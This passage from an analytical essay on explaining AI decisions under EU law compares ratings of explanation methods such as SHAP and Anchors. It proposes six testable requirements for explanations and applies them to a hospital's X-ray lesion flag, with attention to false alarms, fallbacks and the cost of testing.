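| Hard to manipulate | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Short | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Overall score** | | **0.80** | **0.68** | **0.67** | **0.40** |

Anchors scores (1×1 + 0.5×3) ÷ (5×1.5) = 0.33 for robustness, 0.70 for faithfulness and 1 for complexity. The average of the three scores is 0.68.

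The differences below first place are too small to mean much. Sovrano and colleagues list RuleSHAP, a rule-based method, third with 0.67, but by their formula DiCE and another counterfactual method, CEM, have exactly the same score. If DiCE's stability rating rose from 1 to 2, its score would be 0.71, above that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues checked that the ranking holds when the legal weights change by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which are less certain than the weights.

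SHAP's lead is larger, but it does not apply to X-rays, because its top marks for faithfulness are for exact values, which a computer can only estimate with 50 patches. Fresz and colleagues use SHAP as an example of a method whose explanations may be incorrect. The ranking also leaves out Grad-CAM, because that method needs access to a network's internals.

The two studies also disagree about the law. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability under small changes as mandatory for Article 86, while Fresz and colleagues do not require it for any of their three tasks. Both teams included lawyers, so a standards committee could not settle the question simply by reading the legislation.

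Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance, and they plan to test the approach on real systems. For now, the scores are best read as a summary of expert opinion about which methods to try.

### Six candidate requirements

The following list draws on the documents above and the experiments on faithfulness and understanding. No standards body has adopted it, and the pass marks are proposals that a committee would have to try out.

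| Requirement | Source | Test | Who could run it |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Name the question | Elisha and colleagues; Fresz and colleagues | The caption states the result, the alternative and any threshold. An examiner recomputes the explanation for that comparison and gets the same one. | Anyone with the provider's software |
| Depend on the network | Adebayo and colleagues | An examiner scrambles the weights. Over 200 images, the average correlation between old and new maps is between −0.2 and 0.2. | The provider, or a laboratory with access to the weights |
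| Stay stable | Sovrano and colleagues | An examiner makes ten slightly altered copies that get the same result and nearly the same score. In at least nine, the explanation marks the same area or names the same cause. | Anyone who can submit images and see the explanations |
| State the limits | Phillips and colleagues; Günther and colleagues | The system declines or warns on at least 95 of 100 images outside its stated conditions. The deployer reports how often such results are wrong on its own cases. | The deployer, with correctly labelled local images |
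| Be understood | Phillips and colleagues; Xuan and colleagues | Recent recipients of such decisions answer more questions correctly with the explanation than without it. At least 60% recognise questions it cannot answer. | Independent researchers |
| Have a fallback | Fresz and colleagues; the Detroit settlement | If an explanation fails, the person is told so and gets an independent review. An auditor finds no omissions in 59 randomly chosen files. | An auditor or public authority |

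An explanation map needs to be tested for both dependence on the network and stability. An edge detector is very stable, since it draws nearly the same outlines on slightly altered copies of an X-ray, but it ignores the network entirely. Random speckle is different every time, so it can pass the dependence test but fails the stability test. Even a map that passes both may misrepresent what the network relied on, so a disputed case also needs a test that compares how the network's output changes when the marked area is covered and when equally large areas elsewhere are covered.

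Sometimes an explanation will be unstable because the network is unstable. A faithful explanation would then fail the test, and probably should, because the patient cannot do much with a reason that changes when someone saves the file again.

The 60% mark for understanding is roughly what participants reached with the full chatbot that Xuan and colleagues tested. The number of files is 59 because, if the deployer had left out the fallback in 5% of cases, the chance of finding no omission in that many files would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

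The fallback does not replace the explanation that the GDPR requires where Article 22 applies.

### The list applied to the patient's X-ray

Suppose the hospital wants to give the patient a Grad-CAM map from a network like DenseNet-121. The hospital can easily state which question the map answers. The caption could say that the map shows which areas raised the network's score for a lesion, not whether she has one. The caption should also give her score and the threshold.

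The map would almost certainly pass the randomisation test, as it did for Chapagai and colleagues, so the examiner also covers the bright patch on her own X-ray. Suppose her score falls from 0.62 to 0.31, while covering any of five other patches of the same size leaves it at 0.57 or higher (invented numbers). That is good evidence that the network relied on something in the patch. The examiner then shifts the image by a few pixels, adds faint noise and saves it in another format. If the bright patch stays in the same part of the lung in nine of ten copies, the map is stable enough.

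The hospital is more likely to fail the requirement on stated limits. It needs to know what share of lesion flags are wrong among its own patients, and it cannot use another site's figure because the share of false alarms differed between sites in the X-ray study. If radiologists carefully checked about 100 of its flagged X-rays, the hospital would know this share to within roughly ten percentage points. It would also need to test whether the software detects unsuitable images.

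Nobody can yet say that the map passes the test of understanding, because the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues included no such test with patients. Until researchers run one, the hospital has to use the fallback.

A radiologist who has not seen the flag would then read the X-ray, and the hospital would write to the patient. It could tell her that the software had flagged a possible lesion, that 52 of the last 100 such flags at the hospital had been false alarms, and that the hospital had no reliable explanation of the software's result. It would also tell her what the radiologist found. This answers her more urgent question, whether the flag is right, though not why the network flagged her. If she also wants the map, the hospital can give it to her with the caption.

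Article 86 does not cover the patient, so the list would have to reach her another way. The hospital could write the list into its contract with the provider, which would also secure the access the tests require.

### Box-ticking, cost and immature methods

A provider could satisfy the list without helping anybody, by choosing easy images for the tests or adjusting the explanations until they pass. Numerical scores make this tempting. Sovrano and colleagues write that their score can be read as a percentage of "regulatory alignment", and a company might well advertise SHAP's 0.80 as 80% compliance, despite their warning. Examiners can make cheating harder by choosing the images themselves and keeping them secret, but they cannot stop an organisation from treating a pass as the end of its responsibility. This is one reason to be glad that the presumption of conformity does not extend to Article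 86.

Complying with the list would also be expensive. If half of the patients answered a question correctly without the explanation, researchers would need about 340 patients, split into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% with it. The provider could pay for this test once and share the result with every hospital that uses the software, but would have to repeat it after changing the explanation. European legislators, however, have been reducing requirements. For example, the Omnibus lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation.

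Some deployers would save money by always going straight to the fallback. That would be acceptable for X-rays but not for loans, where a reviewer usually has no independent evidence to check the score against.

The most serious objection is that the science is not ready. Fresz and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on how to evaluate explanations and that different methods can contradict each other, so they declined to propose specific validation tests. A bad test could also do harm. If a standard required heat maps to be brightest inside the area that radiologists outlined, a faithful map that showed a network's reliance on pacemakers would fail, and the provider would have a reason to replace it with one that hid the problem.

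This objection applies mainly to the numerical limits for dependence and stability. A committee could first require providers to publish their test results without a pass mark, and set one once it knew which results went with explanations that proved reliable in practice. It has less reason to delay the other requirements, because a hospital can name the question, count its false alarms, ask patients what they understood and offer a second reading whichever explanation method turns out to be best.
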